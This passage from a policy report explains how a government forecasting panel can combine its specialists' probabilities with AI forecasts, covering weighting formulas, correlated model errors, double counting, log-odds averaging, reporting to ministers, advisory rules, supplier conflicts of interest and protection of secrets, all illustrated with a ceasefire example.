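| Existing forecast and models, same weights everywhere | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Existing forecast and models, weights fitted by source | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

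The 95 percent interval for the last figure is 1.80 to 4.90 percent. More elaborate machine-learning methods gained 3.4 to 3.6 percent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the simpler method's result. A ministry therefore has little to gain from a complicated formula.

The improvement varied by source and was close to zero on Polymarket, a large prediction market. On the crowd-forecasting site INFER, the score improved from 0.0716 to 0.0668. The questions most like the ceasefire panel's question about weekly deaths came from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts, where a statistical model produced the existing forecasts. Adding the language models improved the score on these questions from 0.155 to 0.149, but there were only 72 of them, so the gain could easily be luck.

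Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the markets and crowds by the number of people or amount of money involved. The models got an average weight of 0.20 in the quarter of them with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The gains also shrank as participation rose. A panel of eight is a very small crowd, so it may have more to gain from an AI than a busy market does. But a panel's specialists aren't a random sample of forecasters, and the researchers observed this pattern without controlling who took part.

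The paper's most useful result for a panel comes from a second run, in which the models saw the existing forecast before giving a probability. The measured gain from combining the two fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' forecasts improved, from a score of 0.102 to 0.098, but they also moved much closer to the existing forecast, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.60 to 0.84. The formula treats the two sources alike, so a panel that sees the AI's forecast before making its own can likewise add less to the combined forecast.

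The evidence has gaps. The models' training data ended in December 2023 or June 2024, and the researchers ran the models after the events, so they can't rule out that a model had picked up hints of some outcomes. A later test on 1,173 questions from 26 February 2026 onwards found a gain of 0.0023, but the 95 percent interval, −0.0004 to 0.0049, includes zero. The researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800 separate events for a firm answer, and they had 947.

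Today's best systems are much more accurate than those four models, but that doesn't guarantee a larger gain. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber in which the more accurate language models also agreed more closely with human crowds. As AI systems improve, *b* falls, which favours giving them more weight, but they may also give the panel less new information.

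Combining forecasts can also fail to improve on the best single source. Alur and colleagues improved on market prices by mixing in their AI's forecasts on a hard set of questions, but on 76 market questions from ForecastBench the AI alone did best. It scored 0.075, against 0.097 for the market and 0.079 for the fitted mix (lower is better). In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining the best human expert with the best model did worse than that model alone, as did combining all the human experts or all 20 models. An average that gives a weak source as much weight as a strong one will often be less accurate than the strong one alone.

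### How many forecasters several AIs are worth

A ministry that buys forecasts from three AI companies may not get three independent opinions, because the companies' models can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs.

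The formula given earlier for the variance of an average also shows how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth. For *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *r*,

equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 3 and *r* = 0.77, the formula gives 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Averaging the three models removes only about 15 percent of one model's error variance. Spiro puts the equivalent number at about 1.3, which the formula gives only for an unlimited number of such models.

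On a yes-or-no question, the outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction, so a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors doesn't mean that they share 77 percent of their flaws. If the ceasefire collapses, the panel's forecast will have been 0.675 too high and the AI's 0.40 too high. If it holds, both will have been too low. If two forecasters with nothing in common predicted a series of coin tosses, and each strayed from the correct 0.5 by about 0.1 at random, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro says that people's errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from a 2014 study instead of measuring people on the same questions.

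Two other results are better evidence of shared flaws. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 0.07 and 0.14 on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that ask for a quantity, such as a rough order of magnitude, so the randomness of yes-or-no outcomes couldn't inflate the correlation. Across 15 small models, errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than models from different ones. Repeated runs of one model scattered independently around its usual answer, so averaging them removed only the scatter.

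Disease forecasts have the same problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined many teams' models of Covid-19. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), this improved accuracy by 34 percent, but the improvement would have been 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. The models fell into a few families, and correlations within a family often exceeded 0.95.

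A ministry that wants a second AI should therefore choose one that has a good record and whose forecasts differ from the first one's. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried every way of spreading five forecasts across five models on 113 questions. The best combination included Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 0.5 earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The researchers give no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures.

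Spiro also tested whether AI had already influenced human forecasters. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards what the models would have said. The forecasts had moved that way (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts tend to when news arrives. After he allowed for that, he found no statistically significant influence from the models (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, so this is weak evidence that no influence exists. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and they had little reason to copy a model, since the crowd scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better).

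People and models may make the same mistakes without copying each other. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd had overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. After the launch the correlation fell to −0.28, but with five topics and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned the shared biases from what people had written. If so, a panel's errors and an AI's will overlap even when the panellists have never seen its forecast.

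### Choosing the weight for the ceasefire forecast

An organiser can express the AI's weight as a number of panellists, as SAGE's designers did when they counted a model as four or eight average forecasters. The table applies this method to the ceasefire example. The "log-odds" column averages the forecasts' log odds and converts the result back to a probability.

| The AI counts as | AI's share of the weight | Ordinary average | Log-odds average | Median |
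|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.675 |
| A ninth panellist | 11% | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.65 |
| Four people | 33% | 0.583 | 0.593 | 0.60 |
| Eight people | 50% | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.475 |

Suppose the ministry withdraws its aid workers when the combined probability falls below 0.60. The workers stay if the AI counts as a ninth panellist and leave if it counts as eight people. The organiser therefore has to choose the AI's weight before seeing the forecasts, because choosing it afterwards would also mean deciding whether the workers stay.

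Each row suits a different kind of AI. Suppose all eight panellists are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier examples. An AI that is as accurate as one panellist, and whose errors have the same correlation with theirs, should count as a ninth panellist. If its errors have a correlation of only 0.125 with theirs, it should count as four people. An AI that is as accurate as the panel's average forecast should count as eight people.

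The median is useful when the AI has the same weight as each panellist, because one extreme forecast can't move it far. If the AI had misread a date and forecast 0.01 instead of 0.40, the median of the nine forecasts would still be 0.65, while the mean would drop from 0.644 to 0.601. But the median works badly when the AI has a large share of the weight. If the AI's 0.40 is counted eight times alongside the eight panellists' forecasts, the two middle values are 0.40 and 0.55, so the result depends almost entirely on the AI and the panellist with the lowest forecast.

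### Counting the AI twice

All of these weights assume that the AI's forecast has not influenced the panellists' forecasts. In the earlier example, if the panellists have already moved halfway to the AI's forecast, averaging their forecast with the AI's gives 0.469 and raises the AI's share from the intended 50 percent to 75 percent.

In general, if the panellists have given the AI a weight of *k* and the organiser then gives it a weight of *w*,

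AI's true share = *w* + (1 − *w*)*k*

With the weight of 0.14 that forecasters gave the model on SAGE, the AI's true share would be 57 percent and the combined ceasefire forecast 0.518.

Double counting the AI forecast can cancel the benefit of combining. If the panel's score is 0.10, the AI's score is 0.12 and *c* is 0.08, the combined score is 0.095 when the AI's true weight is 50 percent. When its true weight is 75 percent, the combined score is 0.104, which is worse than the panel's score without the AI.

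Using the panellists' independent forecasts avoids having to correct for how far each panellist moved towards the AI's forecast. The organiser could make that correction with arithmetic if everyone moved by the same known fraction. For example, if everyone had moved halfway and the organiser wanted the AI to have half the weight, the organiser would give it no further weight. But panellists move by different amounts on different questions, and the organiser can't recover the original views of those who adopted the AI's number outright.

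Some double counting will still occur. If five of the eight panellists asked a chatbot running the same model before they forecast, and each moved halfway to its answer, the panel's forecast would already give the AI a weight of 0.31. Averaging the panel's and the AI's forecasts equally would then give the AI about two thirds of the total weight. An organiser who learns of this from the panellists' forms can count the AI as fewer people on that question. With *k* at 0.31, giving the AI's forecast a weight of about 0.27 in the average brings the AI's true share back to a half.

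When the panel and the AI both rely on a third source, that source gets more weight in the combined forecast than anyone chose to give it. For example, this happens if the AI copies a market price of 0.60 that several panellists have also looked at. Asking the AI to forecast without the price, and treating the market as a separate source, keeps the weights explicit.

### Averaging log odds

An ordinary average treats the step from 0.01 to 0.02 as equal to the step from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first doubles the chance of the event. Averaging log odds gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The choice of method barely matters for forecasts in the middle of the range, as the ceasefire table shows, but it matters a great deal for rare events. If the panel gives an outbreak a 0.01 chance of crossing a border and the AI gives it 0.20, the ordinary average is 0.105 and the log-odds average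 is 0.048.

Neither the ordinary average nor the log-odds average is clearly more accurate. Peng and colleagues combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models on ForecastBench questions, weighting both models equally. The ordinary average was at least as accurate as both models in 66 percent of pairs, and the log-odds average in 61 percent. But in 33 percent of pairs, the log-odds average came within 5 percent of the score of the strongest model in the comparison, compared with 31 percent for the ordinary average.

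When an organiser averages log odds, a single forecast of exactly 0 makes the combined forecast 0, because the log odds of 0 are minus infinity. The organiser therefore has to replace zeros with a small positive number. Aitchison and colleagues limited their combined forecasts to between 0.05 and 0.95, which suits tournament questions but would hide the difference between a 0.002 and a 0.02 chance of an epidemic. A lower limit of 0.001 would distort forecasts of rare disasters less.

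For most panels, an ordinary average is the better default because an official can check it with a calculator. When the panel and the AI are far apart on a rare event, the organiser should show both forecasts and find out what the AI based its forecast on, since no averaging rule can show whether the AI's 0.20 comes from a hospital report or a mistake.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

An average of several forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose two panellists would each forecast 0.50 with no evidence, and each then reads a separate report that raises her forecast to 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had read both reports would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, and forecast 0.84. The average of the two forecasts is still 0.70. If both panellists had read the same report, 0.70 would be right.

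Statisticians call this correction extremizing. The organiser multiplies the average's log odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 0.5. How large the factor should be depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share, a point Peng and colleagues credit to Satopää and others. They also cite Baron and others for a second reason to extremize, which is that people's stated probabilities tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale.

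Alur and colleagues use the correction described earlier to push their AI's forecasts outward, by a factor of about 1.73 taken from previous theoretical work. When they instead fitted the correction on a different set of questions, the averaged runs scored 0.110 rather than 0.108, so a factor that suits one set may not suit another. The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when pushed outward, and the best factor for them was 1.72.

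A factor of 1.73 would raise the ceasefire panel's average from 0.675 to 0.78. If 0.675 was the right probability, reporting 0.78 would add 0.011 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the gain from adding the AI in the earlier example. The correction also moves any forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth.

There is less reason to push a government panel's average towards 0 or 1 than a crowd of strangers', because the panel's members read the same cables and discuss them. The AI's 0.40 may also have been corrected this way already, in which case pushing the combined forecast would apply the correction twice. The organiser should leave the average alone until a good number of resolved questions show that it is too close to 0.5, for example because events forecast at about 0.70 have happened 85 percent of the time.

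### Setting weights without a track record

Most ministries will start with no resolved questions that both the panel and the AI have forecast. They can still use a simple average, which, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out, requires no information about how accurate the sources are or how their errors are related, although it treats them as interchangeable. The formula also supports starting with a simple average, because if the panel and the AI are equally accurate, *a* equals *b* and the best weight on the AI is one half, whatever the value of *c*.

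Weighting the two forecasts equally also limits the damage if that assumption is wrong. As with the panel's own average, the combined forecast can't score worse than the average of the two separate scores. If those scores are 0.10 and 0.12, the combined score will be 0.11 at worst.

Fitting a weight to a few early results is risky. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) observe that the best-weight formula is only best for someone who knows how large the forecasters' errors are and how they are related. In practice an organiser has to estimate both from past forecasts, which on average adds a penalty roughly equal to the combined score divided by the number of resolved questions. In the example where the true best weight is 0.33, the penalty after 40 questions is 0.093 ÷ 40, or 0.0023. The penalty for using a weight of one half is 0.0017, so it would do better on average than the fitted weight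 until about 56 questions had resolved.

After 40 questions, the fitted weight could easily land anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The ministry would need more questions to estimate it well, and more still if several concerned the same war, because their outcomes would tend to be related. It may have changed AI systems before it had enough questions.

Studies in which fitted weights win had far more data than a panel will have. Peng and colleagues fitted weights on about 500 questions or more in every comparison. With fitted weights, a pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in the group 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for an equal average. Their two weights could add up to more or less than 1, which can also correct forecasts that tend to be too high or too low, but they found that correcting each model separately couldn't generally explain the gains. Combining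 more than two or three models didn't consistently help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, which used 15 models and 254 market questions, Douven (2026) found that fitted combinations beat every single model and the standard averages, and that a simple statistical model did about as well as a neural network.

An organiser can move gradually from equal weights to fitted ones. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar for sources with little history, by blending the weight fitted to that source with one fitted to all questions. After 50 resolved questions from a source, the two counted equally. A panel could replace the overall weight with a starting weight of 0.5:

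weight used = (50 × 0.5 + *n* × fitted weight) ÷ (50 + *n*)

If 25 questions have resolved and the fitted weight is 0.20, this gives a weight of 0.40. The choice of 50 is a matter of judgement, but Tiwari and colleagues tried values from 10 to 200, and even the best improved their score by only about 0.0001. They also allowed negative weights, which move the combined forecast away from a model's forecast, and about a fifth of their fitted weights were negative. A panel with little data should keep the weight between 0 and 1, because a negative weight is more likely to reflect noise than a reliable pattern, and few officials would accept a forecast that rose because the AI's was low.

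Another approach, which needs no outcome data, is to judge forecasters by how often they agree with others. Berger and colleagues note that people who agree more often tend to be more accurate. This could help an organiser spot a panellist whose answers are often careless. It would work poorly for the AI, though, because it would give more weight to an AI that repeated the panel's view and less to one that had information the panel lacked. Agreement would be even less informative if the panellists had seen the AI's forecasts.

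The ministry can also use what it knows about its questions to choose the starting weight. For short-range questions that rest on public evidence, giving the AI half the weight is reasonable, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems performed about as well as superforecasters on such questions. If three of the eight specialists have read intercepted messages about the ceasefire, the panel is probably more accurate, and counting the AI as four people, which gives a combined forecast of 0.583, is easier to defend. For conditional questions, on which AI systems have done worse, the organiser could begin by counting the AI as a ninth panellist. These weights are judgements, so the organiser should write down the reason for each one before the forecasts come in.

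## Reporting to policymakers and protecting the panel's independence

Suppose the organiser of the ceasefire panel counts the AI as four people, which gives a combined forecast of 0.583. The ministry withdraws its aid workers if the forecast falls below 0.60, so a minister who wants them to stay has a reason to dispute it. The organiser must be able to show how the panel, the AI and the formula produced the forecast, and that nobody with a stake in the decision influenced it.

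### Independence from whom

A panel's independence can mean its freedom from the sponsor, from the AI or from the company that sells the AI, or the panellists' freedom from one another. A panel can have one of these without the others. For example, eight specialists who have never felt pressure from a minister may all have taken their forecasts from the same chatbot.

| Independence from | How a panel loses it | Sign in the records |
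|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | Officials hint at the answer they want, drop awkward questions, or request a rerun when they dislike the result | Forecasts move after a minister's speech, although no new evidence has arrived |
| One another | A senior member speaks first, or everyone relies on one briefing | Independent forecasts cluster more tightly than they used to, with similar wording in the reasons |
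| The AI | Panellists see its forecast, or consult the same model privately, before recording their own | The gap between the panel's independent forecasts and the AI's shrinks month by month |
| The AI's supplier | The supplier bets on outcomes, changes the model without notice, or withholds its logs | The AI's forecast jumps when there has been no news, and staff can't find out why |

Each sign can have an innocent cause. For example, the panel and the AI will also converge if public information about the war improves. A better test for pressure from the sponsor is to compare the panel's calibration on events the ministry hoped for with its calibration on events the ministry didn't care about. If the panel gave the hoped-for events an average probability of 0.70 and only half of them happened, while its other forecasts were well calibrated, it has probably been leaning towards what the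 sponsor wanted to hear.

### What the rules on advice require

Britain and the United States wrote most of their rules on expert advice before AI systems could forecast well. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) protect independent advisers from political interference. Under them, the government should publicly explain its policy decisions, particularly those that go against the advice, and a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. The government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) is more detailed and covers both the natural and social sciences. The Food Standards Agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, updated in July 2026, apply to six committees that advise the agency.

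The US government reissued its regulations for advisory committees in December 2025. They appear as *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has one directive on what the agencies write, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and another on their use of AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

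| Rules | Disclosure | Dissent | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Reports identify any outside advice that the committee relied on but did not review | The record gives majority and minority positions, and names the people holding them only if they ask | Members act as individuals in the public interest |
| Food Standards Agency guidelines | Conclusions come with a statement of how robust they are and how much judgement they needed | A minority report carries its supporters' names | The agency tells the committee what it did with the advice, and why |
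| US advisory committee regulations | Minutes include copies of all material the committee received at the meeting | Minutes describe each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it | The agency head must have procedures to keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice |
| US analytic standards | Reports describe the sources and methods behind a judgement and their quality | Agencies bring significant differences of judgement to the reader's attention | Analysts can take complaints of bias or political pressure to an ombuds |
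| US AI directive | Recipients learn when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless security prevents it | Staff can challenge, reject or replace an AI's findings | Staff remain responsible for analysis that uses AI |

None of these provisions covers an AI-generated probability that an organiser averages with the experts' forecasts. The UK code's rule on outside advice comes closest. Panellists can check the facts in the AI's reasoning, but they can't check how the system got from those facts to 0.40, so they should label its forecast as outside advice that they haven't fully reviewed. The code also requires committees to satisfy themselves that the research they use is reliable. Testing the AI on the panel's own questions would be a reasonable way to do that.

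The British and American conflict-of-interest provisions for committees focus on the members. They don't mention the company whose system supplies a forecast, even if that forecast has a third of the total weight.

The US AI directive also has a large gap. Most of it doesn't apply to free public AI that staff use lawfully on the same terms as everyone else and that no agency has modified. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about the ceasefire and adopts its answer may have no duty under the directive to tell the reader. Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 ODNI signed a standard on how agencies cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. That standard may fill part of the gap.

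The UK code's rule on consensus doesn't suit a forecasting panel. Under the code, a committee should aim for consensus, and its members should support any position it settles on. Members of a forecasting panel need to keep their individual forecasts, so the panel's terms of reference should state that they don't have to agree and may defend their own forecasts afterwards.

In the United States, an organiser would first have to find out whether the advisory committee regulations apply. They exclude committees made up entirely of federal employees, and meetings where officials want individual rather than consensus advice. Eight outside specialists who each submit a probability seem to be giving individual advice, but if they meet monthly and the minister receives one combined number, their advice looks collective, and the department would need a lawyer's opinion. If the regulations apply, an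 AI forecast that staff hand out at a meeting becomes part of the minutes.

### Programmes that bring forecasts to officials

The British government started a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), its users included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, who forecast such things as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. INFER (2023), its American counterpart, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries by February 2023. The two programmes agreed in 2023 to ask identical questions about science and technology. The Cabinet Office still wanted crowd-forecasting software in August 2024, when it advertised for a supplier (Cabinet Office, 2024).

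INFER began as a Georgetown University project called Foretell, then moved to the University of Maryland and later to RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The programme has since closed. RAND's online archive of it contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, along with 183,752 explanations they wrote for their forecasts.

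There is little public evidence that officials acted on any of these forecasts. The best example comes from Cosmic Bazaar. In October 2020 its users' answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. The Economist reports that this prompted others to look more closely, and that the forecast later proved right. Drawing attention to a neglected country is useful, but the article doesn't describe any decision that changed because of the forecast.

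RAND's examples are further from government. One of its researchers compared the crowd's forecasts about China's semiconductor industry with those of RAND's own analysts. She told RAND she expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions", but the account doesn't show that any official used the forecasts.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) list five possible reasons why US analysts and officials made so little use of crowd forecasts. They may doubt that the forecasts are accurate, find the platforms too awkward for urgent reports, distrust algorithms they don't fully understand, or see little use for precise probabilities in high-stakes decisions. Analysts may also gain nothing professionally by citing the forecasts. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames bureaucracy for the failure of earlier US platforms and contrasts them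 with Cosmic Bazaar, which succeeded. An AI forecaster is fast enough for urgent reports, but that won't help if analysts have no incentive to cite it. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for fitting forecasting into the structured techniques that analysts already use.

Even less is public about these programmes' use of AI. The published accounts of Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND initiative describe crowds of human forecasters. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined people with models, but it was a research programme, and its volunteers didn't advise ministers. A ministry that sets up a panel with an AI forecaster today has no published example of a similar government panel to follow.

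### A report on the ceasefire

The organiser's report should show the minister the panel's forecast, the AI's forecast and the combined one, and explain why they differ. The draft below fits on a page. The panellist's name and some of the details are invented.

| Part of the report | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the monitoring mission report fewer than 100 conflict deaths in every week until 30 June? |
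| Combined forecast on 20 May | 0.58. This is just below 0.60, the level at which the ministry withdraws its aid workers. |
| Panel, before seeing the AI's forecast | 0.675. The eight specialists ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. |
| AI forecaster | 0.40. It had public reports only. The panel has checked its facts but can't check how it weighed them. |
| Method | The AI counts as four people. The organiser chose this weight on 2 May, before any forecasts came in. If the AI counted as one person the result would be 0.64, and if it counted as eight it would be 0.54. |
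| Panel, after seeing the AI's forecast | 0.64. Six specialists kept their forecasts and two lowered theirs. The combined forecast doesn't use these figures. |
| Reasons for the gap | The AI relied heavily on a bulletin of 12 May about an artillery unit within 20 kilometres of the line. Staff don't yet know whether this is a routine rotation. One specialist knows of a private meeting between the two army commanders, which public reports haven't mentioned. These points may not explain the whole gap. |
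| Dissent | Dr Horvat, who asked to be named, puts the probability at 0.85 because she expects back-channel talks to succeed. Her evidence is in the secret annex. |
| What would change the forecast | If the artillery movement is routine, staff will run the AI again. A new AI forecast above 0.45 would lift the combined forecast above 0.60. |
| Interests and use of AI | The AI's supplier has declared that it holds no bets on this war. One specialist consulted a chatbot before forecasting. |
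| Responsibility | The chair answers for the panel's forecast, and the head of the panel's staff answers for the AI's and for the calculation. The minister decides about the aid workers. |

The combined forecast comes first because a minister with five minutes may read only one number. She can see from the line on method that the decision depends on a debatable weight. The line on what would change the forecast may be the most useful to her, because one inquiry about an artillery unit could settle whether the aid workers stay.

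Reporting the forecasts in words would lose much of this. On the scale in ODNI's analytic standards, the panel's 0.675 is "likely", the AI's 0.40 is "unlikely" and the combined 0.583 is "likely". A minister told that the ceasefire was likely to hold might not realise that the forecast was below her threshold for withdrawal. The standards also prohibit putting a level of confidence and a probability in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse the two. "Staff have low confidence in the artillery report" and "the probability is 0.58" should therefore be separate sentences.

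The range from 0.55 to 0.85 shows how much the specialists disagree. It doesn't mean the true probability is likely to be in that range. All eight estimates could be too high if the specialists have overlooked the same thing, and the AI's forecast lies outside their range.

The UK code and the Food Standards Agency guidelines differ on whether to name dissenters. Naming them lets the minister ring Dr Horvat and ask about the back-channel, but if every number in the report carried a name, some panellists would probably move towards the average for safety. At a conference session reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that high-status experts have little incentive to give explicit numbers, because they risk losing standing if they are wrong. It's better to let each dissenter choose whether to be named, and to keep a confidential record of who gave which forecast for later scoring.

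The organiser should also admit that part of the gap is unexplained, rather than try to account for all of it. Staff can always find reasons for a disagreement afterwards, and some of those reasons will not have affected the numbers.

Some public projects already publish expert and AI forecasts together. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows expert, crowd and AI probabilities for political events, along with the reasoning from three AI suppliers. The group warns that the forecasts have different dates and don't cover the same questions, and it shows which questions changed after the forecasters had answered. A ministry's report needs the same information, because weekend news alone could explain the difference between a panel forecast from Friday and an AI forecast from the following Tuesday.

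### When the minister already has an AI forecast

Ministers can now get a forecast without a panel. Alexander asked a system sold by the forecasting company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7 percent. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. A writer for the Government Analysis Function, the UK civil service's network of analysts, describes a possible future in which ministers ask AI systems directly and analysts write fewer reports.

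Suppose the minister comes to the briefing with a forecast of 0.30 from her own AI system and asks why the panel is so much more optimistic. The chair should first find out what she typed. If she asked whether the ceasefire would "hold", the system may have counted any serious breach as a failure. Staff can enter the panel's exact question into the same system. If the forecast rises to 0.42, the wording accounted for almost half of the gap between her original forecast and the combined one.

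Next, staff should check which model her system uses. If it is the same model the panel's AI forecaster uses, the combined forecast already includes a forecast from that model, so hers isn't a second opinion. She may think two AI systems disagree with her specialists when both forecasts come from one model. If it is a different model with a good record, its 0.42 is worth taking seriously, and the organiser could add it as a source from the next round onwards.

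The chair can then use the reasons in the report to explain the remaining difference, starting with knowledge the specialists have that the AI lacks. Saying "the AI doesn't understand the region" isn't enough unless the panel has been more accurate than the AI on similar questions.

A minister who can get a forecast for $8 can also get ten and use only the one that suits her. Suppose that forecasts from different systems scatter around 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that she wants one above 0.60 so that the aid workers can stay. Each system has about a 40 percent chance of giving her one. If she asks five systems with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. With correlated errors the chance would be lower, but still well above 40 percent. The organiser can prevent this for the official forecast by fixing in advance which system to run, how often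 and on what date, and by recording every extra run.

The UK principles provide a fair procedure if the minister still prefers her own AI forecast. She should normally meet the chair before rejecting the panel's advice, then explain her decision publicly where security allows. Her explanation should name the AI system she relied on. Otherwise, nobody will know whose forecast she followed, and later reviewers won't be able to score it.

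### Suppliers that bet on the outcome

Some companies that sell AI forecasts also use them to trade. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market. Trading profits are some evidence that a system is accurate. A company that bets on its own forecasts also has a strong reason to make them good.

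But a supplier could also profit by giving a client a different forecast from the one it trades on. Suppose its system gives the ceasefire a 0.50 chance of holding, and the supplier has bet that the truce will collapse. It reports 0.40 to the ministry. Because the AI counts as four people, this lowers the combined forecast from 0.617 to 0.583, and the ministry withdraws its aid workers. Their departure may make the truce more fragile, or at least move the market in the supplier's favor. The ministry couldn't detect the change from one forecast, because 0.40 and 0.50 are both reasonable and the outcome won't show which one the system produced.

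A supplier is probably less likely to give a dishonest forecast than to trade on the questions a ministry asks. If a foreign ministry suddenly submits twenty questions about one border, the supplier learns that officials are worried and can profit from that without altering any forecast.

Under the UK code, committee members declare commercial interests that might influence them and withdraw from discussion of matters in which they have a conflict. A contract can hold the supplier to the same standard. The contract should require the supplier to declare its positions on any event the panel is forecasting, stop trading on those events while the contract runs, and keep the staff who see the ministry's questions apart from those who trade. The ministry should also run a second company's system on a few of the questions, since an altered forecast is easier to notice beside an unaltered one. If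 a supplier refuses these terms, its forecasts may still be accurate, but the ministry should use them only on questions where a distorted answer would do little harm.

Harford worries more broadly about forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. He points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future as well as describe it. A ministry can limit its dependence on one company by keeping its own archive of questions, forecasts and outcomes. It can then change supplier and still have the record it needs to judge the next one.

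### Secrets typed into outside systems

A panellist who wants to test an idea may type "two army commanders met privately last week, how much does that help the truce?" into a public chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot then has information that could endanger whoever reported the meeting. SBRI Healthcare, a British funder of medical innovation, already prohibits its assessors from putting confidential application material into generative AI or other outside tools, and treats doing so as a breach of trust. A panel could adopt nearly the same rule.

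Running an AI on the ministry's own secure computers keeps secret material inside the ministry but has another drawback. Under ODNI's AI directive, if a system could reveal classified material it was exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of all that material. If staff gave the AI forecaster the intercepted messages, its probability could become as secret as the messages, and staff couldn't then show it to the five panellists who haven't read them.

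For most panels, it's simpler to give the AI only public information and leave secret information to the specialists who already have clearance. The AI and the specialists then also draw on more distinct information, which helps the combined forecast. Staff can hide which questions matter to the ministry by sending them to the supplier in a large batch with routine ones. If a question would itself reveal a secret, such as whether a named commander is about to defect, no outside system should see it.

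### If the AI is more accurate than the panel

These protections all assume that the panel's judgement is worth protecting, which may not remain true. At the session that Harvard Kennedy School reported, Tetlock found it odd that researchers work so hard on people's forecasting skill when AI could soon match or surpass the best human forecasters. On this view, a ministry that insists on human input accepts worse forecasts for the sake of tradition, and an inaccurate forecast of a ceasefire can lead to deaths.

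The official standards offer some support for this argument. US analysts have to make the most accurate judgements they can from the available information, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring a better forecaster. In the UK, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government's leaders, commissioned a study from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) warns that analysts who don't use AI risk falling short of their duty to cover the relevant information, although AI also adds uncertainty of its own.

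The accuracy a ministry gives up depends on what the panel knows. Suppose the AI's Brier score is 0.10 and the panel's is 0.12. As before, *c* measures how far the AI and the panel make the same errors.

| | *c* = 0.10 | *c* = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Half the weight on each | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Best weight on the panel | 0% | 25% |
| Score at the best weight | 0.100 | 0.0975 |

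In the first column the panel adds nothing, and giving it half the weight for the sake of human involvement makes the forecast 5 percent worse. In the second column the specialists know a few things the AI doesn't, and giving them a quarter of the weight improves the forecast. The ministry can only find out which column applies by collecting independent forecasts from the panel and the AI and scoring them. It couldn't make that comparison if the AI had replaced the panel or the panellists had copied the AI.

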